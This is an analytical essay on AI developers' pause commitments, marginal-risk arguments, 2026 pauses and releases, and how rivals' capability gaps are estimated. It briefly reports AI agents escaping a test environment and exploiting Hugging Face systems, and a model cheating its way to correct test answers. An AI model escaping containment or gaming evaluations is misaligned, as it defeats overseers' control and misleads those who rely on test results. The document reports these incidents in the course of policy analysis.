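The threshold may already matter. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic announced in a securities filing on 10 November that it had met the threshold, judging by the models it expects to build. Days earlier, METR, an outside evaluator, had concluded in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the models of mid-July might plausibly have crossed it. If a highly capable model is imminent, whether Anthropic must delay depends on what it believes about its competitors.

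### A situation that has not yet arisen

Anthropic gave up its earlier promise because one developer might pause to improve its safeguards while others continued without strong ones. The least careful companies would then set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do useful safety research. Anthropic wrote in version 3.0 that this situation "has not yet arisen" but looked likely enough to prepare for. Version 3.4 has the same wording.

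The premise behind the rewrite is therefore a forecast about how competitors would behave. The forecast is reasonable, and it would have been a poor plan to wait for the situation to arise before preparing for it. But several parts of the forecast could each turn out to be false. Competitors might slow down too, or they might continue with strong safeguards. A developer that paused for three months might also keep enough staff, customers and computing power to continue safety research. Anthropic has not named an indicator for any of these possibilities. It did pause the general release of new advanced models in November 2026 (Eadicicco, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, 2026), but that is a smaller step than pausing development.

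### Counting only the risk that a company adds

*Marginal risk* is the risk a developer adds beyond what other developers' systems already pose. A company that uses this measure can accept that AI is dangerous and still go ahead, arguing that its own model adds little risk.

Anthropic must publish a competitive landscape analysis if it judges that systems like its own are imposing a high level of risk across the industry, and if it justifies going ahead partly by its marginal contribution to that risk. The analysis must appear in its next Risk Report, which it publishes every three to six months, and compare its present and future models, and their safeguards, with those of relevant competitors. Anthropic must also explain how the comparison affected its assessment of risk, what benefits it expects from continuing, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

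Normally the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, approve a Risk Report. If marginal risk plays a major role in the decision, the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve the report. The Trust is an external body that Anthropic consults about changes to the policy.

This is fairly close to a proper check on a premise, because someone must write down the claim about competitors and people outside management must accept it. However, Anthropic sets no standard for how accurate the comparison must be. Outsiders may see only part of it, since the company can redact commercial secrets from the public version. Anthropic must obtain an external review only when a report covers a highly capable model and also omits so much that readers could not judge its conclusions, but since April 2026 the Trust has been able to request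 one at any time.

A company's marginal risk also depends on what the company compares itself with. Suppose five companies offer models that could help someone make a biological weapon, and an attacker needs only one of them. The chance of an attack is 1% a year if no such model is available and 5% if at least one is. If one company withdrew its model, the chance would still be 5%, so each company could truthfully say that its marginal risk is zero. But if all five keep their models available for that reason, the chance of an attack stays four percentage points higher than it would be without them.

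The same argument is much weaker for accidents. Suppose instead that each of the five companies has a separate 1% chance of losing control of its own model. The chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.99⁵, or 4.9%. If one company stopped, the chance would fall to 3.9%, so that company was adding nearly its full 1% even though the other four were running the same risk. A developer can therefore use marginal risk to defend releasing an ability that is already widely available, but hardly to defend training a model that it may not be able to control.

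Anthropic has changed the baseline it uses to judge the risk its models add. In 2023 it compared them with search engines and textbooks. Version 2.2 of its safety framework used the online resources of 2023 for chemical and biological weapons, and version 3.4 still defines one of its weapons thresholds by what people could do with the best AI models of 2023. A competitor's dangerous release doesn't change these baselines, but it does change marginal risk, which Anthropic now defines by reference to the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". Calling those risks unavoidable assumes that Anthropic's own choices can't reduce them. Some of the risk is avoidable if competitors would copy a stricter safeguard, or if a government would require it once one company had shown that it worked.

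### Clauses at other companies

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, in its version of April 2025, resembled Anthropic's older policy in keeping strict safeguards as the default. If another developer released a system with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI could reduce its own requirements on four conditions:

1. It had rigorously confirmed that the risk landscape had changed.
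2. It publicly acknowledged the adjustment.
3. It had assessed that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
4. It kept its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

This condition was easier to check than Anthropic's lead scenario, because a release is easier to confirm than a forecast of when a rival will reach some level. The fourth condition is less protective than it looks, because it ties OpenAI's minimum to whichever dangerous developer is least careful. OpenAI has since rewritten the framework, so these conditions show its approach in 2025 and may not be its current policy.

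Under OpenAI's 2018 Charter, a rival's closeness to AGI could be a reason to stop competing, rather than a reason to hurry as in the racing argument. The company promised to stop competing with another project, and start assisting it, if that project was "value-aligned" and "safety-conscious" and came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. The Charter reaches a different conclusion from the racing argument because its promise also depends on whether the rival would handle AGI well. OpenAI gave no test for that, so a company that always judged its rivals insufficiently safety-conscious would never have to stop.

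Google DeepMind separated its own plans from its advice to the industry a year before Anthropic did. The February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework recommended some protections to developers collectively, because they would do little for society unless all relevant developers adopted them. Google DeepMind added that its own adoption might depend on whether others adopted similar protections, but it did not specify how many others or how similar the protections had to be.

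Meta built the comparison with rivals into its risk threshold. Under its February 2025 framework, a model reached the critical level if it would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out one of the catastrophic scenarios that Meta listed. If a competitor's model already offered the same help, Meta could argue that its own model's help was no longer unique. Meta would then need no exception to its framework and would have none to announce, whereas OpenAI's 2025 conditions ensured that the public would hear about any adjustment.

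A company that signs the safety and security chapter of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, agrees to go ahead only if it determines that the systemic risks from its own model are acceptable. But the company sets the criteria for what is acceptable, and those could include a comparison with rivals. xAI signed only this chapter, and Meta declined to sign the code.

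### The argument over the 2026 change

When Anthropic (2026) rewrote its safety policy, it reported that the earlier version had partly worked. That version had led the company to build better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted similar frameworks within months. Anthropic had also hoped that reaching a capability threshold would show the world that AI had become dangerous and prompt competitors and governments to act too, but this hadn't happened.

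Tests were less conclusive than the company had expected. Its models now passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But the tests didn't show that the risk was high, and laboratory studies took so long that more powerful models were available before they ended. Meanwhile, governments had turned towards competitiveness and growth. A company that paused in those conditions would have little evidence to persuade others to pause too.

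Some of the safeguards the old policy pointed towards may also be more than one company can achieve alone. Anthropic cites a RAND report on protecting models from theft, which describes the highest of its security levels as "currently not possible" and likely to need help from the national security community. According to GovAI, Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, also stressed how much effort even the existing safeguards had taken. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes one executive's explanation that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

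Another argument for the change is that if crossing a threshold means an expensive pause, the people who decide whether a model has crossed it have a strong reason to find that it has not. Of the three options GovAI considers, it thinks the best was for Anthropic to drop the promise, explain why and offer more transparency in return. The other two were to keep the promise and pause, which would have meant falling behind, or to keep it and use the exception, which would have encouraged Anthropic to understate its marginal risk.

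GovAI's Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund reached that view gradually, after a rather negative first reaction, and they still think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. Breaking a promise to pause would have damaged the company's reputation, and keeping it would have been a credible warning because pausing requires a sacrifice. Publishing a report in which the company calls the risk unacceptable and then defends going ahead will not have the same effect. Williams and Freund also worry that other companies will weaken their own promises without copying the new transparency measures, and they argue that a company that blames a collective action problem should push harder for regulation.

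However, they note that Anthropic kept all its existing safeguards and that its reports now cover some models it uses only internally. The loss of the promise troubled them less than it did other critics, partly because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause. The old exception had already made the promise conditional, although Anthropic let many people believe it was binding.

The case for candour is strong, but candour alone doesn't justify the change of default. Anthropic could have moved the old exception from a footnote to the first page, admitted that it might well use it, and still kept strict safeguards until it had shown that a competitor was both close and careless. That would have left an incentive to understate marginal risk, but so does version 3, because a low estimate can still justify going ahead. A better argument for the new default is that if one company can't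 meet the strict safeguards alone, having them as a default leaves it permanently in breach or permanently paused. This argument applies to security against the most capable states, but it is less persuasive for measures a single company could take alone, such as the minimum spending on safety that GovAI suggests Anthropic could have promised.

Anthropic's chief executive has since given somewhat different reasons for not stopping. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls a pause infeasible and undesirable because authoritarian states must not build AI first, because AI has great benefits, and because Amodei believes it can be built safely. He also wants the whole field to slow down, and proposes laws that would limit its pace. The rivals in his argument are foreign governments, while those in Appendix A are competitors of any kind. Evidence that China had fallen two years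 behind would therefore undermine his first reason, but it would not trigger the lead scenario if another American company were still close.

### How the default decides unclear cases

A default matters most when a rival's progress is hard to measure. Suppose Anthropic has just built a highly capable model and estimates that its nearest competitor will have one in four months. The policy does not define "soon", so assume it means within three months. The lead scenario then applies only if there is clear evidence that the true lead, *L*, is more than three months.

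If the errors in the estimate follow a normal distribution with a standard error of σ months, then

P(*L* > 3) = Φ((4 − 3)/σ),

where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a normally distributed quantity falls less than *z* standard errors above its mean. If σ is 3, the probability is Φ(0.33), or about 63%. If σ is 0.5, it is Φ(2), or about 98%. The best estimate is four months in both cases, but few people would call 63% clear evidence.

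If "clear" means at least 95% confidence, the modest default has Anthropic delay only when it is clear that the lead exceeds three months, while the strict default has it delay unless it is clear that the lead is shorter.

| Estimated lead | Standard error | Chance that the lead exceeds 3 months | Modest default | Strict default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 0.5 months | 98% | Delay | Delay |
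| 4 months | 3 months | 63% | Go ahead | Delay |
| 2 months | 3 months | 37% | Go ahead | Delay |
| 2 months | 0.5 months | 2% | Go ahead | Go ahead |

The two policies lead to the same action when measurements are good, and that action depends on the facts about the rival. When measurements are poor, the policies lead to opposite actions, and neither action changes if the estimated lead is four months rather than two. With a standard error of three months, the evidence is unclear for any estimate from about −2 months (the rival is already ahead) to about 8. Under the modest default, a promise about a three-month lead would therefore not bind Anthropic until its estimated lead reached about eight months.

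A standard of proof also implies a judgement about which mistake is worse. If *p* is the probability that the lead is long enough, delaying does less expected harm whenever a needless delay is less than *p*/(1 − *p*) times as bad as a needless rush. At 63% that ratio is 1.7, so someone who thinks the two mistakes are about equally bad should delay, even though the evidence is far from clear. Someone who requires 95% is treating a needless delay as 19 times as bad as a needless rush. Anthropic may not hold that view. It has promised to delay if the evidence is clear, and its policy allows but does not require a delay on weaker evidence.

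Even when the lead scenario applies, it may not apply for long, because the lead shrinks as Anthropic waits and the duty to delay ends when Anthropic no longer believes the lead is significant. If a significant lead also means three months, a four-month lead allows one month of extra safety work. The wording lengthens the delay a little by requiring clear evidence only to begin it. If Anthropic needed clear evidence throughout, the delay would end after about five days, even if its estimate of the lead had a standard error of only half a month.

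The default also affects how hard a company tries to measure its lead over rivals. Under the modest default, a company that wants to go ahead loses nothing by estimating its lead poorly, and a better estimate might oblige it to stop. Under the strict default, the same company has to show that a rival is close, which gives it a reason to measure its lead well but also to exaggerate the results. Anthropic's policy before 2026 would have only partly created the incentive to measure well, because the footnote set no standard of proof, and the company could have lowered its safeguards on a 37% chance that a careless rival was about to overtake it.

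## What have companies done when those conditions were tested?

In 2026 Anthropic built a model that it thought too dangerous to release widely, and OpenAI twice halted part of its training. These events tested some of the conditions in the companies' policies and some of the claims behind them.

### Anthropic's lead in April

On 7 April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but gave access only to selected technology and cybersecurity companies because of the model's hacking ability. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), no AI company had launched a new model that way before. If Anthropic was well ahead of its competitors, it seemed to be in the position the lead scenario describes, with a dangerous model and time to spare.

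The scenario did not apply because it covers only highly capable models, which Anthropic defines by their ability to automate AI research, and Anthropic judged that Mythos Preview crossed none of its capability thresholds. Hacking is not among the four kinds of catastrophic risk that the policy covers, so even a two-year lead over competitors in hacking would not have required Anthropic to delay. Its restraint in April therefore went beyond what this clause required.

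It is harder to say whether Anthropic had a significant lead. Two days after the announcement, Axios reported that OpenAI was finalising its own product with advanced hacking abilities for a small group of partners. In June, OpenAI gave vetted security firms a "more capable" version of an existing model, GPT-5.5-Cyber (Axios, *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model*, 2026). On 6 August, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability in its next model, Astra. A model with that ability could, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help.

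Anthropic's staff had been using Mythos Preview since 24 February, six weeks before the public heard of it. Measured from that date, OpenAI was about six weeks behind if its April product matched Mythos Preview, four months behind if the June model was the first to match it, and more than five months behind if only Astra did. Nobody can tell which figure is right without results from the same tests. To judge its lead in April, Anthropic would also have had to forecast the later releases. Anthropic probably did lead in hacking for a while, but this comparison falls short of the "clear evidence" that the lead scenario requires, and it covers no competitor except OpenAI.

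The scenario may get its first real test soon, now that Anthropic has announced that it meets the threshold for automated research.

### The February Risk Report

In February, Anthropic published the first report required by its new policy. The *Risk Report* (2026) set out to assess both the marginal risk of each danger and its "absolute" risk, which is the risk the whole industry would impose if every developer had models and practices similar to Anthropic's.

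Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as very low. It rated the risks of sabotage by its models and of help with known kinds of chemical and biological weapons as "very low but not negligible", and the risk of help with new kinds of these weapons as low but substantially uncertain. Because these ratings were low, Anthropic did not need to argue that its competitors were just as dangerous. Nor did its policy yet require it to give readers an analysis of competitors, which it must do when risk across the industry is high.

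Its case for continuing rested instead on the benefits of being a leading developer, such as showing that safety practices are practical and informing the world about AI. This is a version of the claim that being at the frontier gives a developer influence.

The absolute measure can be low even when the industry is dangerous. Suppose each of five developers would have a 0.2% chance of causing a catastrophe in a year if it were as careful as Anthropic. The absolute risk is then about 1%. If two of the five are ten times as dangerous, the real chance is about 4.5%, but the absolute measure stays at 1% because it is calculated as if every developer behaved like Anthropic. A company that relied on this measure alone could keep rating the risk as low and never have to publish the analysis of its competitors.

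### METR's review

Anthropic asked METR to review the part of the report on automated research, in which Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6, its most capable model at the time, was far from able to automate research in any important field. Anthropic based this partly on a survey of how its own staff used the model.

METR did not think this evidence was enough to support the conclusion. The survey was small, its questions were too coarse, and METR had found in earlier research that well-calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". More seriously, it had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before fully automating it.

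METR would probably have rejected the conclusion based on the report's evidence alone. It still agreed that the risk was very low, because of evidence that appeared after the model's release. METR's own tests indicated that the model could not do such research, and nobody had publicly reported that it had automated a major field. Anthropic was expected to revise the public report in response.

So Anthropic was probably right, but it had not shown this when it made the decision. The later evidence would also be a poor basis for deciding about a faster-moving model, since public reports of automated research would appear only after the automation had happened. METR therefore recommended that Anthropic also report evidence that would give earlier warning. METR's doubts in November about the mid-July models show how quickly a sound judgement can go out of date.

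The episode also suggests that the clauses about competitors will be hard to apply. Anthropic struggled to support a claim about what its own models could do, even though it can test them however it likes and survey its own staff. It has far less information about the models its competitors are training.

### Whether the Mythos analysis was late

Anthropic's policy also required it to explain how a new model changed the latest Risk Report. It had to publish this explanation when it "publicly deployed" a model significantly more capable than those the report covered. If a model used only inside the company posed significant risks beyond those of its public models, Anthropic had 30 days to publish. It published its explanation for Mythos Preview on 7 April, six weeks after its staff began using the model and some weeks after its first outside partners did.

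Critics argued that giving partners early access was already a public deployment, so Anthropic published its discussion late. They pointed out that Anthropic seemed to treat the 7 April announcement as a public deployment, although the general public could not use the model then either. The opposing view is that "public" ordinarily means open to anyone, in which case Anthropic owed nothing under this rule and published its discussion early. The critics have the better argument if Anthropic did regard the April release as public, because the first partners and the roughly 40 organisations added later were all selected.

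The 30-day rule is less clear. Anthropic thought the overall risk from sabotage was very low but higher than for earlier models, and people can reasonably disagree about whether that is a "significant" additional risk. The policy set no deadline for Anthropic to decide, so a company could use a model for months before determining that the 30 days had begun.

A delay of a few weeks probably did little harm in itself. But the parties could not agree on whether Anthropic had kept its promise, even though the dispute was about its own model and it knew the exact dates and users. "Significant lead" and "soon" are no more precise than "publicly deploy", and the facts needed to apply them are much harder to establish.

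### What OpenAI stopped

OpenAI began to slow down in the summer, after its AI agents escaped a test environment in July and exploited systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's own posts describe in fair detail what it stopped.

| Date | What OpenAI stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| After the July incident | Use of its most advanced models in research clusters, where they could run code or use tools with internet access | It soon restored a limited form of this work, then reviewed the rest case by case |
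| 7 August | Internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements | Much of it was still on hold on 18 August |
| By 18 August | Reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks |
| By 18 August | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Still on hold on 18 August, with no end date |
| 25 September | Training, testing and tool use of its newest models | Probably about four weeks |

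The August entries come from OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) and *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The September pause came five days after another escape. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, reported that the security upgrades made after the Hugging Face attack had proved insufficient. The Beijing news site 千龙网 reported in *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) that customers kept their access to ChatGPT throughout. The four-week estimate assumes that OpenAI restarted around 23 October, when it published *Securing our frontier model training environment*, which has a section on resuming training.

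None of these pauses depended on a condition about competitors. OpenAI acted because of what its own models had done or might be able to do. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI's safety framework required it to slow work on Astra until the right safeguards were in place. The company voluntarily told the White House about the delay, which Axios thought might be the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing one of its own models over hacking risks.

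### What the pauses cost

OpenAI wrote in August that its safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and by November it was describing the September pause as having "a real competitive cost". The only figure the August post gives for these effects is OpenAI's estimate that its new monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing power needed for the work being monitored.

If AI software doubles in efficiency every six months, as Sytsma's model assumes, developers make up the 20% increase in computing needs in log₂(1.2) × 6 months, or about seven weeks. This delay happens once, not every year, because progress continues at its usual rate after the software has improved enough to offset the extra computing. Seven weeks is probably too high an estimate for OpenAI as a whole, since the company does not monitor all its work.

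The pauses themselves add about six weeks of interrupted training, though other research continued. Even if OpenAI lost the full 13 weeks, its setback would be about three months. That would be serious if its nearest competitor was two months behind, but not if that competitor was a year behind.

The commercial harm looks smaller than OpenAI has implied. It had released Astra by 11 September, only five weeks after announcing that it could not rule out critical hacking ability. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported that demand for Astra was so heavy that OpenAI, short of computing power, stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. By November the company had a stronger version, GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI might have been further ahead without the pauses, but they did not stop it from competing.

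### Whether a company can slow down alone

OpenAI slowed down first, without an agreement. In August its main competitor saw no need to follow, according to *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026). So the claim that no company can slow down alone is false if it means that a company cannot pause at all.

Supporters of racing usually mean the more moderate claim that a company which pauses will fall so far behind that its restraint is useless. This combines two predictions, that competitors will carry on and that the pausing company will lose a great deal of ground. Anthropic's response in August supports the first. The evidence went against the second, at least for pauses of two to four weeks. These events don't show what would happen if a company stopped for six months, which is closer to the pause A was considering in the opening example.

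OpenAI's circumstances also favoured pausing in some respects. The company had an excellent model nearly ready to sell, and its existing products kept earning money while it improved its security. Pausing also served its own interests, because another escape could have damaged its reputation or led to lawsuits. A company with a weaker product and less money that paused purely for the public's benefit might suffer more. OpenAI also wasn't entirely alone in slowing down. The Beijing article reports that Anthropic, after similar incidents in outside tests of its models, moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability work and paused non-essential training.

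These events also bear on the forecast behind Anthropic's policy change in February, that a lone pause would leave the field to less careful developers. In August OpenAI paused to improve its safeguards, while Anthropic and others continued. Anthropic would say that its own safeguards were strong, so this was not quite the situation it had feared. Still, OpenAI remained able to do safety research and resumed with better security. Anthropic could reasonably conclude that a short pause by one company is less self-defeating than it expected, and that its policy should distinguish short pauses from long ones.

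OpenAI could do much to settle the question by publishing its estimated lead over each competitor before and after the pauses, along with the test results behind those estimates. Without this information, "a real competitive cost" could mean that OpenAI lost a week or three months.

### The November proposal

On 30 November, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, asked all leading developers to accept shared limits. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they argued for continuing to build smarter AI while limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits would loosen as safety methods improved and people's abilities grew. Developers would have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*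 that OpenAI wants shared rules so that cautious developers are not left behind.

OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. If a model gives probability *pᵢ* to the *i*th of *N* words that actually occur, then

perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) Σ ln *pᵢ*).

A model that gave every correct word a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8. If it improved to one in four, its perplexity would fall to 4, so lower scores are better. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed the idea the week before and published the company's own scores.

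A single number is convenient for checking whether a competitor is close, but perplexity scores are comparable only if every developer uses the same text and none has trained on it. Perplexity may also miss abilities that a model gains from later training or better tools. A limit set relative to human ability also requires a way to convert a text-prediction score into a comparison with people, which perplexity does not provide.

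The proposal leaves out most of what would make it enforceable. As Constantin notes, Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a developer that broke the rules. They say only that the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. In a short commentary, *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) calls this a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. Downes is right if each developer decides when its own limit moves, but a moving limit can still bind a company if somebody else decides.

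### What would persuade the others

Several executives have called for a slowdown that includes their competitors. Altman told OpenAI's staff in September that the company might coordinate a voluntary pause with other developers, Siddiqui reported, citing Bloomberg. Altman also backed a call by Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, for the most advanced developers to slow down somewhat. But Altman says pacing development does not mean stopping innovation, according to Kanchwala's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*. The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want* reports that OpenAI has also said it wants an international body able to slow AI development.

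The fullest statement of OpenAI's position came from its global affairs chief. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) promised that the company would slow or stop work on systems it could not sufficiently safeguard. That promise does not depend on what competitors do. For the industry, he asked for mandatory national rules, independent assessments and shared standards on when development should slow or stop. He did not say what OpenAI would need to see from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or a Chinese developer before it joined a coordinated pause.

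This omission matters because if every company says it will slow down when the others do, and none says what evidence it would accept, all of them can sound willing while none has to act. A company could make an offer that others could test, such as delaying its next large training run for three months if two named competitors let outsiders confirm that they were doing the same. OpenAI's proposal for a common measure is a step towards this because it includes at least one number that others could check. The laws Amodei proposes to limit the pace would avoid the problem within one country, because companies would no longer have to trust one another's promises, but they would leave open what evidence he would want from China.

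### Criticism of Anthropic's policy change

Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause also drew criticism. In July, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) praised the company's transparency and its tests for dangerous behaviour, but urged it to restore its pause commitments and replace qualitative thresholds with numerical ones.

In Anthropic's favour, it restricted access to Mythos Preview when the lead clause did not require it to. When it released a safer version in June, an executive told Axios that the company was being "deliberately more conservative". It lets outside evaluators criticise its evidence, as METR did, and in November it paused the general release of new advanced models. It defends building such models on the grounds that others would build them anyway, perhaps less carefully.

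This conduct does not fully answer the criticism. Anthropic chose each of these steps and could choose differently next time, whereas a commitment to pause would tell outsiders in advance what to expect. Careful releases make each model less dangerous to the public, but they are not evidence that somebody else would have built self-improving AI just as soon. If Anthropic's work brings that technology forward by a year, its caution has to reduce the danger enough to make up for the lost year. If competitors would have built it just as soon anyway, the case for a commitment to pause is much weaker.

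## How can a rival's AI capability be estimated from outside?

Whether competitors would build a technology just as soon depends largely on how far behind they are. Outsiders rarely see a company's unfinished models, so they usually start from the models it has released and estimate when the leader had something equally good.

### The look-back calculation

The standard method takes the follower's score on a test and finds the date when the leader first reached that score. If the follower scores *s* on date *T*, and *L*(*t*) is the leader's best score up to date *t*, then

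gap = *T* − (the earliest *t* at which *L*(*t*) ≥ *s*).

Suppose a follower scores 70 on 1 November. The leader scored 68 on 1 June and 72 on 1 August. If the leader improved steadily between those dates, it reached 70 halfway through, on about 1 July, so the follower is about four months behind.

The leader released nothing in July, so its steady improvement is only an assumption. An analyst who counts only released models would date the leader's first score of 70 to 1 August and put the gap at three months, while counting from the last model that the follower beats gives a gap of five months. scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, reports a range from an underestimate to an overestimate, and a second figure from trend lines fitted through many releases. A trend line is less sensitive to the timing of one release, but it can hide a real change in the pace of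 improvement.

The calculation also misses unreleased models. If the leader in the example has a private model three months ahead of its public one, the follower's public model is about seven months behind the leader's best model. If the follower also has a private model, two months ahead of its public one, the gap between the two companies' best models is about five months. Anthropic's staff, for example, used Mythos Preview for six weeks before the public heard of it.

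### The latest estimates

In the most recent estimate, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka compared only publicly available models, using a general index from Artificial Analysis, a company that scores AI models. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, had the same score as Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic had released 64 days before Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November. By 3 December the gap had grown to 93 days, only because 29 days had passed without a better open-weight model.

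Moonshot was already selling access to the model on 23 October, according to *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026), which gives a gap of 52 days. The same model, with the same score on the same index, can therefore be 52, 64 or 93 days behind, depending on how the gap is counted. The premise that China is "less than 90 days behind" is true on the first two counts and false on the third. The gap also grows between releases, so a follower that releases a model every four months and is two months behind at each release is six months behind just before the next one.

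Estimates of the lag are longer for hacking. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used an index from the research group Epoch AI. The best open-weight model on the index, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai (also known as Zhipu), matched the score that the best closed models, whose developers keep the parameters private, had reached six to seven months earlier.

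The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, known as CAISI, combines many tests with a method from school examinations called item response theory. It treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. A model with ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability

*p* = 1/(1 + e^(−(θ − δ))).

A computer finds the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit all the results. In May, CAISI (2026) reported a score of 800 for the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro and 1260 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, on a scale where each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. The 460-point gap multiplies the odds by about 14, so GPT-5.5 would solve about 93% of tasks on which DeepSeek V4 Pro had an even chance. CAISI judged DeepSeek's model to be about as capable as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier.

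Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June. In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found it similar overall to an American model from December and similar in hacking ability to one from February. CAISI's newest test of a Chinese model, from 17 September, covered GLM-5.3's hacking ability. CAISI found the model to be the most capable open-weight model at hacking, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, an Anthropic post by Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026).

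### Why estimates for the same model differ

Several groups have measured the same two models, which makes it possible to separate the effect of the method from the effect of time. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, by yaroslavvb, used another Artificial Analysis index. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), focused on hacking, and Clark (2026) gives the detailed results in *Import AI 465*.

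| Model | Tests | Estimated gap |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek's own selection | About 2 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | General index, used by yaroslavvb | 2.2 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI, five fields | About 8 months |
| GLM-5.2 | General index, used by yaroslavvb | 3.4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, 70 narrow hacking tests | 4.3 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, one long simulated attack | Just under 7 months |
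| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, hacking | About 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, four fields | About 6 months |

Estimates of how far DeepSeek V4 Pro lags behind the American frontier differ by a factor of four, and random error explains almost none of the difference. CAISI's margin of error for the model was 28 points either way. The American frontier had risen by roughly 460 points in eight months, or 57 points a month, so that margin amounts to about half a month of progress. The choice of tests changes the estimate by six months.

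Tuning to benchmarks is probably part of the explanation. Developers can train for a public test deliberately, or its questions can leak into their training data. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found open models four to six months behind on public ones but eight to ten months behind on private ones. CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results and included two that developers could not have trained on. On one, which involves rewriting software in another programming language, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 78%.

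But tuning can't be the whole explanation, because DeepSeek's model also scored only 32% against 71% on a public set of hacking puzzles. The private tests may also involve longer or less familiar work, at which Chinese models are weaker for other reasons. AISI's results for GLM-5.2 fit this explanation, since the gap was wider on the long attack than on the narrow tests.

Saturated tests, on which all good models score near the maximum, make followers look closer to the leaders than they are. GLM-5.2 scored 97.8% on a set of problems from a Stanford mathematics tournament, and Mythos Preview scored 95.0%. But on CAISI's private programming test, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and Mythos Preview scored 80%. The age of a test can also matter a lot. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports Z.ai's figures for its next model, GLM-5.3, which scored 88.2 on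 version 2.1 of the programming test Terminal Bench but 28.3 on version 3.0.

The gap also depends on the field, and even the leader can change between fields. Lee found this for OpenAI and Anthropic in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. A single figure for all fields depends on how much weight the analyst gives to each.

Smaller errors come from how evaluators run a test. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on mathematics with a special prompt from Z.ai, and the model scored 5–10% lower without it. Evaluators can also overrate a model that cheats if they check only its final answers. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the security company Irregular found GLM-5.3 doing this.

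Private tests and long tasks are the better guide for a company deciding whether a rival could soon match its most dangerous abilities, because they are closer to the work that matters. For the two models in the table, the general index gave gaps about three to six months shorter than CAISI's. If that difference also applies to Kimi K3.1 Pro, the model was five to eight months behind when Moonshot released its weights, rather than the index's two. Two models are weak evidence for this correction, and a CAISI test of Kimi K3.1 Pro would be much better.

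### How the gap has moved since 2024

The available histories differ on when the gap was widest. yaroslavvb's figures peak at 9.8 months with DeepSeek V3 in December 2024. *How far behind are open models?* puts the smallest gap at around January 2025, when DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1. In Raschka's figures, R1 was 130 days behind, compared with 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 in 2024. Llama is American, so histories of open-weight models don't track Chinese models alone.

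Recent changes are smaller and also mixed:

- Epoch AI put the average gap for open-weight models at three months in October 2025, and Epoch AI put it at four months in May 2026.
- AISI's estimate for hacking fell from six to ten months through most of 2025 to four to seven months in mid-2026.
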